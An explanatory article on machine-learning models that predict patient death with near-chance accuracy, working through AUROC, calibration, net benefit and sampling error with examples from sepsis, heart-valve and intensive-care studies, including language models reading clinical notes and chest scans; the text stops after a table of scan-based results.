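# Machine-learning predictions of death that barely beat chance, and what they mean for clinical use

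## What a mortality model does and what chance performance means

A mortality model is a rule or program that estimates each patient's risk of dying within a stated time, as a probability or a score. Intensive care units have used such models since the 1980s. APACHE II, published in 1985, adds up points for a patient's age, long-term illnesses and worst measurements on the first day, and researchers still compare new models with it. Many newer models use machine learning, in which software uses the records of thousands of past patients to set the weight of each measurement.

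A high score can prompt hospital staff to watch a patient more closely, move them to intensive care, or talk with them about what they want near the end of life. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed models meant to prompt these conversations in *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer*, because US guidelines advise against aggressive cancer treatment in the last months of life and doctors otherwise have to judge from experience when those months have begun. Hospitals can also use scores for triage (deciding who gets a bed or a treatment first) and to plan operations, discharge and follow-up.

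All of these uses assume that the scores separate patients who will die from those who will not. Most published models do this far better than chance. A minority perform close to chance, and what that means depends on how the model was built and tested.

### From records to a probability

Developers first decide whose death to predict, from what moment, over what period and with which information. A 2022 model listed in *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lv, Gao and Yu, 2026) is typical. It predicts whether intensive-care patients with sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, will die before leaving hospital. It has six inputs: age, breathing rate, urine output, a consciousness score and two blood values. Its developers took the records of 8,817 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital.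 They fitted the model to 7,054 of the patients and tested it on the other 1,763.

A mortality model should use only information available at the moment of prediction. If its inputs include a blood test taken after the outcome, the model will look better than it could be at the bedside, a problem called label leakage. In their review of intensive-care models, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) found that some studies set the moment of prediction at admission or in the first 24 to 48 hours, others set it at the diagnosis of sepsis, and others updated the prediction as data came in.

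The time horizon varies just as much. Of the 75 sepsis studies in that review, 20 mainly predicted death in hospital, nine death within 28 days and eight death within 30 days, while another 20 had a variable horizon or did not specify one. *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* (Aerts, Rosengren and colleagues, 2026) covers models with horizons from one month to five years. Two mortality models may therefore predict different outcomes.

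Mortality models mostly use ordinary patient information. *Global performance of machine learning models to predict all-cause mortality* (Delpino, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) covers 88 studies. Of these, 86 used demographic data such as age and sex, and 78 used diagnoses, vital signs or medical history. Fewer than half used laboratory results, and 18 used imaging or heart tracings.

### The measures

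**Discrimination** is how well a model assigns higher risks to patients who die than to those who survive. A model can discriminate well even if all its predicted risks are wrong.

The usual measure of discrimination is the **AUROC**, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Suppose two patients die, with predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three survive, with predicted risks of 30%, 10% and 5%. That makes six pairs of one death and one survivor. The first patient who died outranks all three survivors and the second outranks two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half. In general,

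AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (deaths × survivors).

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for random scores. A value clearly below 0.5 means the model tends to rank survivors as higher risk than patients who die. The curve plots the share of deaths a model flags against the share of survivors it flags, at every possible cut-off. For a model at chance, the curve is a straight diagonal, so a cut-off that flags 20% of the deaths also flags 20% of the survivors.

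**Calibration** is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death, about ten should die. Calibration is separate from discrimination. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the average risk is right on average but has an AUROC of 0.5.

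The **base rate** is the share of patients in the group who die within the stated time. For example, a German registry of 28,147 transcatheter aortic valve replacements, in which doctors thread a new heart valve into place through a blood vessel, had a 30-day death rate of 3.11%, or about 875 deaths (cited in Alizadehasl, Abdi Bastami and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*).

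Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is almost useless when so few patients die. A model that predicts survival for everyone in the German registry is 97% accurate but misses all 875 deaths. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives both patients in every pair the same score.

This empty rule can even have higher accuracy than a useful model. Suppose that 31 of 1,000 such patients die, and that a model flags everyone with a predicted risk above 10%. That cut-off is the **decision threshold**, the predicted risk above which clinicians would act. If the model flags 100 patients and 15 of them die, it has caught nearly half of the deaths. But it has also raised 85 false alarms and missed 16 deaths, so its accuracy is only 90%, compared with 96.9% for the empty rule. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy an "improper" measure at thresholds like this one, meaning that a model with the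 wrong probabilities can outscore a model with the right ones.

**Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who die. In the example it is 15%, against a base rate of 3.1%. The **AUPRC** (area under the precision-recall curve) summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds. Its chance level is the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.15 for these patients would be about five times the chance level, while an AUROC of 0.15 would be far below its chance level of 0.5.

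Some researchers prefer the AUPRC when deaths are rare because they think the AUROC makes the model look better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that the two figures differ because they measure different things, and that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation, changes with the base rate and does not directly count survivors whom the model correctly did not flag. They accept that the AUROC does not fully describe a model's performance. Another measure, net benefit, assesses whether the deaths caught are worth the false alarms.

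A **baseline** is the simple comparator that a model must beat, such as age alone, an existing bedside score or logistic regression (a long-established statistical method that adds up weighted inputs). In one example from the valve review, a machine-learning model reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the standard surgical risk score on the same patients. Part of that lead may be because the machine-learning model also used information from after the procedure.

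Across 17 comparisons in the sepsis literature, Mazza and colleagues found a median gain of 0.108 over the best bedside score, ranging from a loss of 0.013 to a gain of 0.203. Logistic regression is harder to beat. In the valve studies it averaged 0.787, while the machine-learning families ranged from 0.765 to 0.813. None of those differences was statistically significant, but the data were too limited to show that the methods are equivalent.

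**External validation** means testing a finished model on patients from a place that did not supply its training data. The valve model just mentioned scored 0.79 on German patients held back from its development and 0.75 on 6,693 procedures in Switzerland.

### Where the labels come from

Papers often describe an AUROC with a word. The best-known scale for this comes from a statistics textbook by David Hosmer and colleagues. *An Overview of the Assessment of Logistic Regression Models*, by Shang, Robinson and Wulff, reproduces it from the 2013 edition, which presents it as a set of general guidelines. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, by White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), collects several competing scales, two of which are in the table below. The other two rows come from the sepsis review by Lv and colleagues and from *Comparative Evaluation of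 PRISM III, PIM 2, and PELOD Scores*, a study of mortality scores in a children's intensive care unit in India.

| Source of the scale | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosmer textbook, 2013 | poor | poor | acceptable | excellent | outstanding |
| Breast MRI study, 2009 | failed | poor | fair | good | excellent |
| COVID-19 study, 2022 | no label | acceptable | fair | good | excellent |
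| Lv and colleagues | no label | no label | moderate | moderate | high |
| *Comparative Evaluation of PRISM III, PIM 2, and PELOD Scores* | no label | no label | acceptable | good | excellent |

An AUROC of 0.65 is "poor" on two of these scales and "acceptable" on a third. White and colleagues found no clear origin or scientific basis for the cut-offs, which they attributed to a preference for round numbers.

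These labels also don't indicate whether a model is safe. Nobody derived the 0.7 threshold from what happens to patients when clinicians act on a score, and Van Calster and colleagues state that no AUROC value makes a model useful. A model with an AUROC of 0.72 could do harm if a false alarm leads clinicians to withdraw treatment, while one at 0.65 might be worth having if a flag leads only to an extra visit from a nurse.

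The labels influence researchers. White and colleagues plotted 306,888 AUROC values extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. Unbiased reporting would give a smooth curve, but they found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. They attribute this to some researchers re-analysing their data, or choosing among several models, until the result passes one of these thresholds.

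In what follows, **near-chance** means an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.60, and **weak** means about 0.60 to 0.70. The 0.60 boundary is a convention like the others, though a fairly common one. On the breast MRI scale, values below it count as "failed", and Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* loosely calls anything under 0.6 poor. At an AUROC of 0.55, a patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a survivor in 55 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. In a small study, sampling error alone can produce a gap of that size.

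### What published models score

Against that scale, near-chance results are rare in print.

| Review | Patients | Studies | Average AUROC | Studies with external validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delpino and colleagues | Adults, any condition | 88 | 0.831 | 8% |
| Alizadehasl and colleagues | Heart-valve replacement | 67 | 0.791 | 27%, counting tests on later patients |
| Lv and colleagues | Sepsis | 72 | 0.79 on patients not used for training | not given |
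| Mazza and colleagues | Sepsis in intensive care | 75 | not pooled | 36% |
| Aerts and colleagues | Heart failure | 56 | not pooled | 23% |

In the broadest of these reviews, by Delpino and colleagues, scores ranged from 0.512 to 0.99, and only five of the 88 studies scored below 0.70. The lowest score came from a study of 2,291 healthy people aged 70 or over. This is not very surprising, because similar people are harder to rank by risk, and the researchers had excluded the sick people whose deaths are easiest to predict.

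Performance varies widely around these averages. For valve replacement, Alizadehasl and colleagues pooled mortality results from 20 separate groups of patients and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a model's true AUROC would probably fall in a comparable new setting. The interval was 0.480 to 0.940, with the lower end slightly worse than a coin toss. They estimated about a 77% probability that a model would reach at least 0.70 in a new setting, which leaves nearly one chance in four of a weak or near-chance result.

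Scores also varied with study quality. Five valve studies with a high risk of bias averaged 0.895, against 0.747 for the other 15. Five studies are too few to prove that poor methods inflated the scores, but the gap is large enough to make the overall average look too high. Timing may matter too. Models restricted to information from before the procedure averaged 0.767, and the four that used later information averaged 0.866, but this difference could be due to chance.

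Mazza and colleagues did not average the sepsis results because the studies differed too much in patients, starting points and prediction horizons. One model for sepsis with liver injury scored 0.856 in internal testing, 0.880 in one outside database and 0.697 in another. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 of the 75 studies to be at high risk of bias. Sixty-nine of the 75 used some version of the Boston database, so the literature covers rather few independent groups of patients despite its many models.

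Prospective testing, in which researchers run the model on new patients before anyone knows the outcome, is rarer than external validation, and only three of the 75 sepsis studies included it. For most published mortality models, the reported AUROC therefore describes how well the model sorted old records, usually from the same place as its training data.

Near-chance models are probably more common than the published figures suggest. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* notes that studies of tests with an AUC below 0.5 are unlikely to be published. White and colleagues also found fewer values than expected between 0.54 and 0.55, and more than expected between 0.56 and 0.57. They suspect that some researchers consider values up to 0.55 too close to chance and adjust the analysis until they get a higher one.

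## What a near-chance score can do for patients: the arithmetic

An AUROC measures how often a model scores a patient who dies above one who survives. Clinicians look after whole wards, so the numbers of deaths caught and false alarms raised mean more to them. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients and 300 of them die before discharge, a base rate of 3%. Suppose also that a mortality model's scores form two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, one for the 9,700 survivors and one for the 300 who die. The second curve peaks slightly higher on the scale, by a distance of d standard deviations.

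Under these assumptions d alone determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula comes from comparing the scores of a randomly chosen patient who died and a randomly chosen survivor. The first score minus the second averages d, and because both scores vary, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero. Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derived the AUROC for a predictor that follows a bell curve in both groups in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*. *Genomic Prediction of 16 Complex Disease Risks* gives a version for curves of unequal width. Real scores only roughly follow such curves, so the counts below are approximate.

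An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a difference of 0.18 standard deviations (d) between the mean scores of patients who die and those who survive, and an AUROC of 0.80 to a difference of 1.19. At 0.55 the two groups' score distributions overlap almost completely. The typical patient who dies has a higher score than 57% of survivors, compared with 88% at 0.80.

Now set the cut-off so that it flags the top tenth of survivors, which is 970 false alarms.

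| | Random flagging | AUROC 0.55 | AUROC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors flagged | 970 | 970 | 970 |
| Deaths caught, out of 300 | 30 | 40 | 139 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.0% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| Death rate among patients not flagged | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The near-chance model flags ten more of the patients who die than random flagging would. Of every 100 patients it flags, 96 survive, compared with 97 under random flagging, a difference that a nurse answering the alerts would be unlikely to notice. The patients it does not flag are hardly safer than the average admission.

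### Net benefit

Whether 40 deaths caught are worth 970 false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. Net benefit builds that judgement into the score. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, trace the method to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin. For n patients and a decision threshold t,

net benefit = (deaths flagged / n) − (survivors flagged / n) × t / (1 − t).

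The last term is the threshold risk expressed as odds. A clinician who would act only when the risk of death is at least 5% accepts up to 19 false alarms for each death correctly flagged, so each false alarm subtracts 1/19 of a correctly flagged death from the score. Per 10,000 admissions, the near-chance rule scores 40 − 970/19, or about −11, and the rule with an AUROC of 0.80 scores about +88.

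Scores are measured in correctly flagged deaths, so +88 is as good as flagging 88 patients who go on to die and nobody else. Flagging no one scores zero. The near-chance rule scores below zero, so it is worse than having no model, even though it does better than random flagging (−21). Flagging all 10,000 patients scores −211. A model has to beat both flagging no one and flagging everyone, because a hospital can do either without software.

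*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison to two checks. A model beats flagging no one exactly when its positive predictive value is above the threshold. It beats flagging everyone exactly when the death rate among the patients it leaves unflagged is below the threshold. The near-chance rule fails the first check because its positive predictive value is 4%, below the 5% threshold. It passes the second because the death rate among unflagged patients is 2.9%, also below 5%.

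The risk threshold for treatment has to come from the treatment's benefits and harms, not from the model. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes a side effect about as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. Treatment breaks even for patients with a 10% risk of heart attack, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

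A prediction of death can lead to very different actions, so the threshold for acting can lie almost anywhere. An extra set of vital signs might be reasonable at a 2% risk. Vickers and colleagues also mention palliative surgery for advanced cancer, where a high predicted risk of death within three months would be a reason not to operate. Most surgeons would presumably want that risk to be far above 5% before deciding against surgery. Clinicians also disagree about the threshold for the same action. In Van Calster and colleagues' description of a model for ovarian tumours, doctors from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for advanced surgery. Analysts therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the two defaults, in a graph called a decision curve.

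### A calibrated near-chance model repeats the base rate

The cut-off in the example came from a choice to flag a tenth of survivors, and not from the patients' predicted risks. A calibrated model with the same AUROC would behave differently. For a patient whose score is x standard deviations above the average survivor, the true odds of death are

(300 / 9,700) × exp(dx − d²/2).

When d is 0.18, the exponential stays close to 1, so about 95% of patients get a risk between 2.1% and 4.1%. To reach 5%, a patient needs a score more than three standard deviations above the survivors' average. About 11 of the 10,000 patients have such a score, and on average fewer than one of them dies.

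The calibrated near-chance model flags almost nobody at a 5% threshold, and its net benefit is zero to the nearest whole death. It gives clinicians little information beyond the base rate, which is already in the hospital's annual statistics. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 gives the middle 95% of patients risks from about 0.2% to 15%. At the same threshold, it flags about 1,610 patients, including 168 who die, for a net benefit of +92.

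In this set-up, d is also the standard deviation of the patients' log-odds of death. Researchers can therefore invert the AUROC formula to calculate how widely a published model spreads its patients' risks. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* does this for heart-disease models to estimate how much a scan adds to the spread.

A model like this is nearly useless but also nearly harmless. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, prove that if the observed death rate matches the predicted risk at every level of risk, the model's net benefit cannot fall below that of either default. Hoessly's two checks show why. With that calibration, patients whose predicted risk is above the threshold have an average death rate above it, and patients whose predicted risk is below the threshold have one below it, whatever the AUROC. The guarantee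 holds on average, so a small sample can still show a loss by chance.

### How weak models do harm

The guarantee disappears when a hospital acts on a fixed quota. Suppose a follow-up programme has room for about a thousand patients, and managers fill it with those who score highest. They can always fill it using the near-chance model, because any ranking has a top tenth, even when the patients in it barely differ from the rest. This rule scored −11, and it is worse than doing nothing at any threshold above its positive predictive value of 4%. With the 0.80 model, the same quota breaks even at a threshold of 12.5%.

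Wrong probabilities can do more damage. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 on its training records might have an AUROC of only 0.55 on new patients, yet still spread its probabilities as widely as if it were performing at 0.80. Its high risks would then be too high and its low risks too low, which statisticians call **overfitting**. At a 5% threshold, this model flags about 1,500 patients, of whom 58 die, and its net benefit is −18.

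A model can also overestimate everyone's risk. Suppose a near-chance model ranks patients as before but doubles everyone's predicted odds of death, perhaps because it came from a hospital with sicker patients. A patient with a true risk of 3% gets a prediction of 5.8%, just over the threshold. The model flags nearly 8,000 of the 10,000 admissions, and its net benefit drops to −153. The same doubling lowers the 0.80 model's net benefit by about 26, to +65. The near-chance model is more fragile because its predictions are close together, so a modest error can push most of them across the threshold.

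Van Calster and Vickers found the same in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, using simulations built on the same pair of bell curves. They generated 500,000 patients for each combination of AUROC, from 0.57 to 0.998, and event rate, then distorted the correct risks in various ways. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit, especially when discrimination was poor. Models became harmful, meaning worse than one of the two defaults, when they overestimated risk and the threshold was above the event rate, or underestimated risk and the threshold was below it. Predictions too close to the average never made a model harmful.

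A model with a respectable AUROC can still do harm. Van Calster and Vickers developed a model on 150 Norwegian patients with testicular cancer to predict which patients had only benign tissue left after chemotherapy, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, which is still fair or acceptable on most of the scales in use. But its probabilities were too extreme, and at thresholds up to 15% it was worse than treating every patient as positive. When they corrected the probabilities, the harm disappeared. That kind of correction usually doesn't change how a model ranks patients, so it would make a harmful near-chance model harmless but no more informative.

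### When a weak model is worth using

The best case for a weak model is a cheap action whose threshold happens to sit near the base rate. Here are net benefits per 10,000 admissions when each model is calibrated and flags everyone above the threshold:

| Decision threshold | False alarms accepted per death caught | Flag everyone | AUROC 0.55 | AUROC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | +102 | +102 | +168 |
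| 3% | 32 | 0 | +21 | +134 |
| 4% | 24 | −104 | +1 | +110 |
| 5% | 19 | −211 | 0 | +92 |

At a 3% threshold, flagging everyone and flagging no one are equally good, so a model even slightly better than chance improves on both. The near-chance model flags 4,667 patients, catches 161 of the 300 deaths and has a net benefit of +21. If a flag leads to a second look at the chart, a hospital might reasonably use the model.

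The gain disappears at slightly lower or higher thresholds. At 2% the model flags almost everyone and at 4% almost no one, and the hospital could do either without a model. A hospital can therefore count on the +21 only if it knows its threshold to within about one percentage point and the model is calibrated. Thresholds near the base rate also inherently make weak models look better. Some developers choose the cut-off from the data by maximising the Youden index, which adds the share of deaths flagged to the share of survivors not flagged. Van Calster and colleagues object that this amounts to setting the threshold at the base rate, whatever the clinical decision is.

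Running a model also takes effort, and Vickers and colleagues describe a way to subtract that effort from its net benefit. The deduction depends on how many patients a clinician would be willing to run a perfect model on to find one death. If the answer is 200, the deduction is 1/200, or 50 per 10,000 patients. The near-chance model then falls from +21 to −29, while the 0.80 model still has +84. When software reads data already in the record, the clinician might accept 2,000 patients per death. The deduction is then only 5, and the weak model's net benefit stays positive. So whether a weak model is worth having depends partly on whether someone has to draw blood or fill in a form for it.

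Few developers do this calculation. In cardiac surgery, where machine-learning models are an alternative to established risk scores, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that decision curves were still uncommon. Where researchers had drawn them, using a large national database, the gain over the established score was modest.

Decision curves for real mortality models also show a benefit over only a narrow range of thresholds. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* tested four models that used light-sensor readings taken at admission from children with suspected or confirmed infection. The models beat both defaults at thresholds between about 3% and 10% for babies up to six months old, and between about 2% and 6% for children from six months to five years. Those curves come from held-out parts of the same dataset, so the ranges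 could be narrower in another hospital.

Clinical guidelines already rely on scores that rank patients only modestly. Doctors use the CHA2DS2-VASc points score to decide who should take blood thinners among people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. *Visceral Embolic Events in Atrial Fibrillation* cites a 2017 study of 212,058 patients in which the score had an AUROC of 0.56 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.58) for loss of blood supply to the bowel. Yet the yearly rate of these events rose 3.6-fold, from 0.36 per 100 patients at the bottom of the scale to 1.28 at the top. The AUROC can stay near chance despite such a difference because most patients have scores in the middle of the scale.

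CHA2DS2-VASc was designed to predict stroke, not bowel events, so 0.56 may understate how well it predicts stroke. *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men* describes a British study of nearly 79,000 patients in which scores of this type only modestly predicted death, stroke and other clots. CHA2DS2-VA, a version that leaves out the patient's sex, did better than the original. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* reports that European guidelines adopted that version in 2024 on the basis of expert consensus. The example shows that guideline committees accept modest discrimination when a score informs a decision about a known treatment. Their approval doesn't measure net benefit, and it can't be extended to a mortality model with no treatment attached.

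### How sure anyone can be of a 0.55

All of this assumes that the AUROC really is 0.55. Any study measures it on a limited number of patients, and the measured value moves around by chance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for its standard error that researchers can work out by hand. With A for the AUROC, D for the number of deaths and S for the number of survivors,

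SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D × S) }

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen patients who died both outrank one random survivor, and Q₂ is the probability that one random patient who died outranks two random survivors. Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error depends almost entirely on A and hardly on the exact shape of the score curves, so they proposed the simple approximations Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

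For an AUROC of 0.55, Q₁ is 0.379 and Q₂ is 0.390. A study with 30 deaths among 1,000 patients has a standard error of 0.055, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.44 to 0.66. That interval is too wide to distinguish a weak but real model from one that ranks patients backwards. With 3,000 deaths among 100,000 patients, the standard error is 0.0055 and the interval is 0.54 to 0.56.

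The standard error here depends much more on the number of deaths than on the number of patients. If the small study kept its 30 deaths but added survivors until it had 100,000 patients, its standard error would fall only from 0.055 to 0.054. At a 3% base rate, a study needs about 140 deaths, or some 4,700 admissions, before the confidence interval around an observed 0.55 excludes 0.50. For checking calibration, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, which means nearly 6,700 admissions at this base rate.

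Researchers could correctly describe the model in the large study as significantly better than chance, because its AUROC is nine standard errors above 0.50. But the extra patients only make the estimate of 0.55 more precise. The top tenth still contains 40 deaths per 10,000 admissions, and the net benefit at a 5% threshold is still −11 per 10,000. Statistical significance measures how confident we can be that a model's ranking is better than random, and with enough records even an AUROC of 0.51 will be significant.

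Methodologists disagree about how much sampling error should count when deciding whether to use a model. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should pick the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as a commuter would take the bus route that has been faster on average. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty around net benefit, for instance with confidence bands. For near-chance models, Hoessly's advice seems safer because the possible gain is so small that a slight sampling error can hide a loss. The bus comparison is also imperfect because a hospital, unlike the commuter, can choose neither option and do without a model.

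### Why similar patients cap the AUROC

A near-chance AUROC can also come from a model that has every patient's risk exactly right. If one patient has a true 20% risk of death, another has a 40% risk, and exactly one of them dies, it will be the 40% patient about 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the pair lowers the model's AUROC even though both predicted risks were correct.

When all the patients in a group have similar risks, most pairs are closer than that one. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) gives a formula for correct risks spread evenly between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, with mean m:

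AUROC = ½ + (b − a) / (12 × m × (1 − m))

For risks between 20% and 40%, the result is 0.58. For risks between 2% and 4%, close to the range that the calibrated near-chance model gave the 10,000 admissions, it is 0.56. Widening that range to 0–6% raises the result to 0.67. *The Risk Distribution Curve and its Derivatives* (2009) makes the same point with two groups whose average risk is 6.8%. No score can discriminate well in the group where everyone is close to the average, but discrimination is much better in the group whose risks vary widely.

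van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, tested the idea by simulation. He gave 100,000 imaginary patients a risk each, and then had events strike them at exactly those rates, so that a patient with a 1% risk had a 1% chance of an event. When the risks followed a bell curve between 0 and 100%, this perfect model had an AUROC of 0.67. Squeezing the same curve into the range from 25% to 75% cut it to 0.58. Only when most patients had risks near 0 or near 100% did the AUROC reach 0.93. In every version the perfect model's net benefit was higher than that of both defaults, and its advantage was largest at a threshold equal to the average risk.

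Van Dalen's conclusion that people should judge risk scores by their calibration goes too far for mortality models, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would also be well calibrated. But the simulation does show that a target such as 0.80 may be unreachable in some groups of patients.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes the effect in real data. Across several studies of a heart-disease model, the AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of participants' ages. A second model, QRISK2, discriminated less well in general practices with older patients and more smokers. This may be because patients' risks varied less there, but the risk factors may also matter less in those populations.

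*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a benchmark that can partly separate the two explanations. The benchmark is the AUROC a model would have if all the risks it predicts for the new patients were correct. If the observed AUROC is 0.56, a benchmark of 0.57 means that the patients' similarity to one another accounts for the low figure, while a benchmark of 0.75 means that the model's weights are wrong for these patients.

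The benchmark doesn't account for information the model lacks. A model that uses only age and sex will predict similar risks for a ward of 80-year-olds, so its benchmark will be low even if a blood test could separate those with a 1% risk from those with a 20% risk. The cap on the AUROC applies to the information the model uses, and a better measurement can raise it.

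## Tests on stored records: what a near-chance result is compared with

Researchers usually test a mortality model on stored records, where they already know who died. An AUROC close to 0.50 has three possible explanations. The model may fail to use predictive information in its inputs. The inputs may lack that information, as patients' bed numbers would. Or the deaths in that group may have been impossible to predict from any measurement. A hospital can replace a poor model and can sometimes collect better inputs, but neither helps if the deaths were unpredictable.

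Testing a baseline on the same patients helps to tell a poor model from poor inputs. If another model scores much higher with the same inputs, the first model failed to use information they contained. If the same kind of model scores much higher with other inputs, the original inputs probably contained too little information. The comparison needs the same patients because the AUROC also depends on how much risk varies among them.

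*Rolling Day-Wise Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Patients With AKI on CRRT* (2026) tested models that predicted death one day ahead in intensive care patients with sudden kidney failure who were on continuous dialysis. Some models used 60 clinical measurements, and others used 40 measurements from the pressure sensors in the dialysis machine.

| Inputs | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical measurements | Gradient boosting | 0.717 |
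| Clinical measurements | Logistic regression | 0.710 |
| Clinical measurements | k-nearest neighbours | 0.590 |
| Dialysis-machine pressures | Logistic regression | 0.589 |
| Dialysis-machine pressures | Decision tree | 0.552 |

The scores of 0.590 and 0.589 are almost identical but have different causes. The k-nearest neighbours method, which predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past patients, scored 0.590 on measurements from which logistic regression got 0.710, so the model was poor. Logistic regression scored only 0.589 on the machine pressures, although it had worked on the same patients with clinical data. The likelier cause there is that the pressures carry too little information, but a method better suited to pressure waveforms might get more out of them. The recall figures imply only about 62 deaths in the test data, so each AUROC could be off by 0.07 or 0.08.

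No baseline can prove that deaths were unforeseeable, because even if every method fails on every available input, the decisive measurement may be missing from the records. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) tries to separate shortfalls caused by the learning method from limits set by the measurements, for many diseases. Across methods tested on the same patients, the estimated limit stayed fairly stable while the methods' actual results varied widely. But that limit, like the cap on the AUROC among similar patients, applies only to the measurements that were taken.

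### Clinical notes

*Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared language models given only physicians' notes with conventional models given structured data (vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, procedures and drugs). The records came from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, with more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. About 13% of cases ended in death in hospital. To prevent label leakage, the researchers left out discharge summaries and notes written after the outcome.

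| Inputs | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general language model | 0.51 |
| Notes | MedGemma, small medical language model | 0.51 |
| Notes | Llama3-Med42-8B, small medical language model | 0.53 |
| Notes | Language model fine-tuned for the task, with medical literature | 0.527 |
| Structured data | Logistic regression | 0.624 |
| Structured data | LightGBM | 0.866 |
| Both | XGBoost | 0.920 |

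LightGBM and XGBoost both build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The obvious interpretation of the table is that notes contain almost no information about who will die.

The published AUROCs for the study's four language models probably come from yes-or-no answers, which discard any ranking among patients who got the same answer. When a model answers only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of the share of deaths it flags and the share of survivors it doesn't flag. For all four models, that average matches the published AUROC to within rounding. MedGemma flagged 99% of the patients who died, but also 98% of those who survived. Claude flagged 13% of the deaths and 12% of the survivors.

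The logistic regression's 0.624 also equals this average, so it may be too low for the same reason. LightGBM's average is 0.71, far below its published 0.866, so the published figure must have been calculated from graded probabilities. Part of the gap between the results from the notes and those from the structured data may therefore come from how the researchers scored the models.

Adding the fine-tuned model's answer and its written reasoning to the structured data also raised XGBoost's score from 0.835 to 0.920 and LightGBM's from 0.866 to 0.890. The reasoning text apparently contained information missing from the yes-or-no answer.

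Notes predicted death much better in Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model with downloadable weights, the discharge summaries of patients with one of 11 types of cancer and asked whether each would die within 90 days. The risk score was the probability that the model assigned to the answer meaning death. The model had no training for the task and was given no examples, and its mean AUROC across the cancers was 0.858. Changing only the wording of the question gave 0.828.

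The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies had different patients and outcomes. Their notes also differed, since a discharge summary covers the whole hospital stay, while Datta and colleagues used notes written during it. But the results do rule out a general claim that notes cannot predict death.

### Chest scans

*Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment* (Xue, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four compact models that accept both images and text. It used INSPECT, a database of 23,248 chest scans from 19,402 patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Each model received the scan alone, the patient's earlier records alone, or both. The table gives the AUROC for death, averaged over horizons of one, six and 12 months, with no worked examples in the prompt.

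| Model | Scan only | Records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.500 | 0.686 | 0.724 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.500 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MedGemma | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

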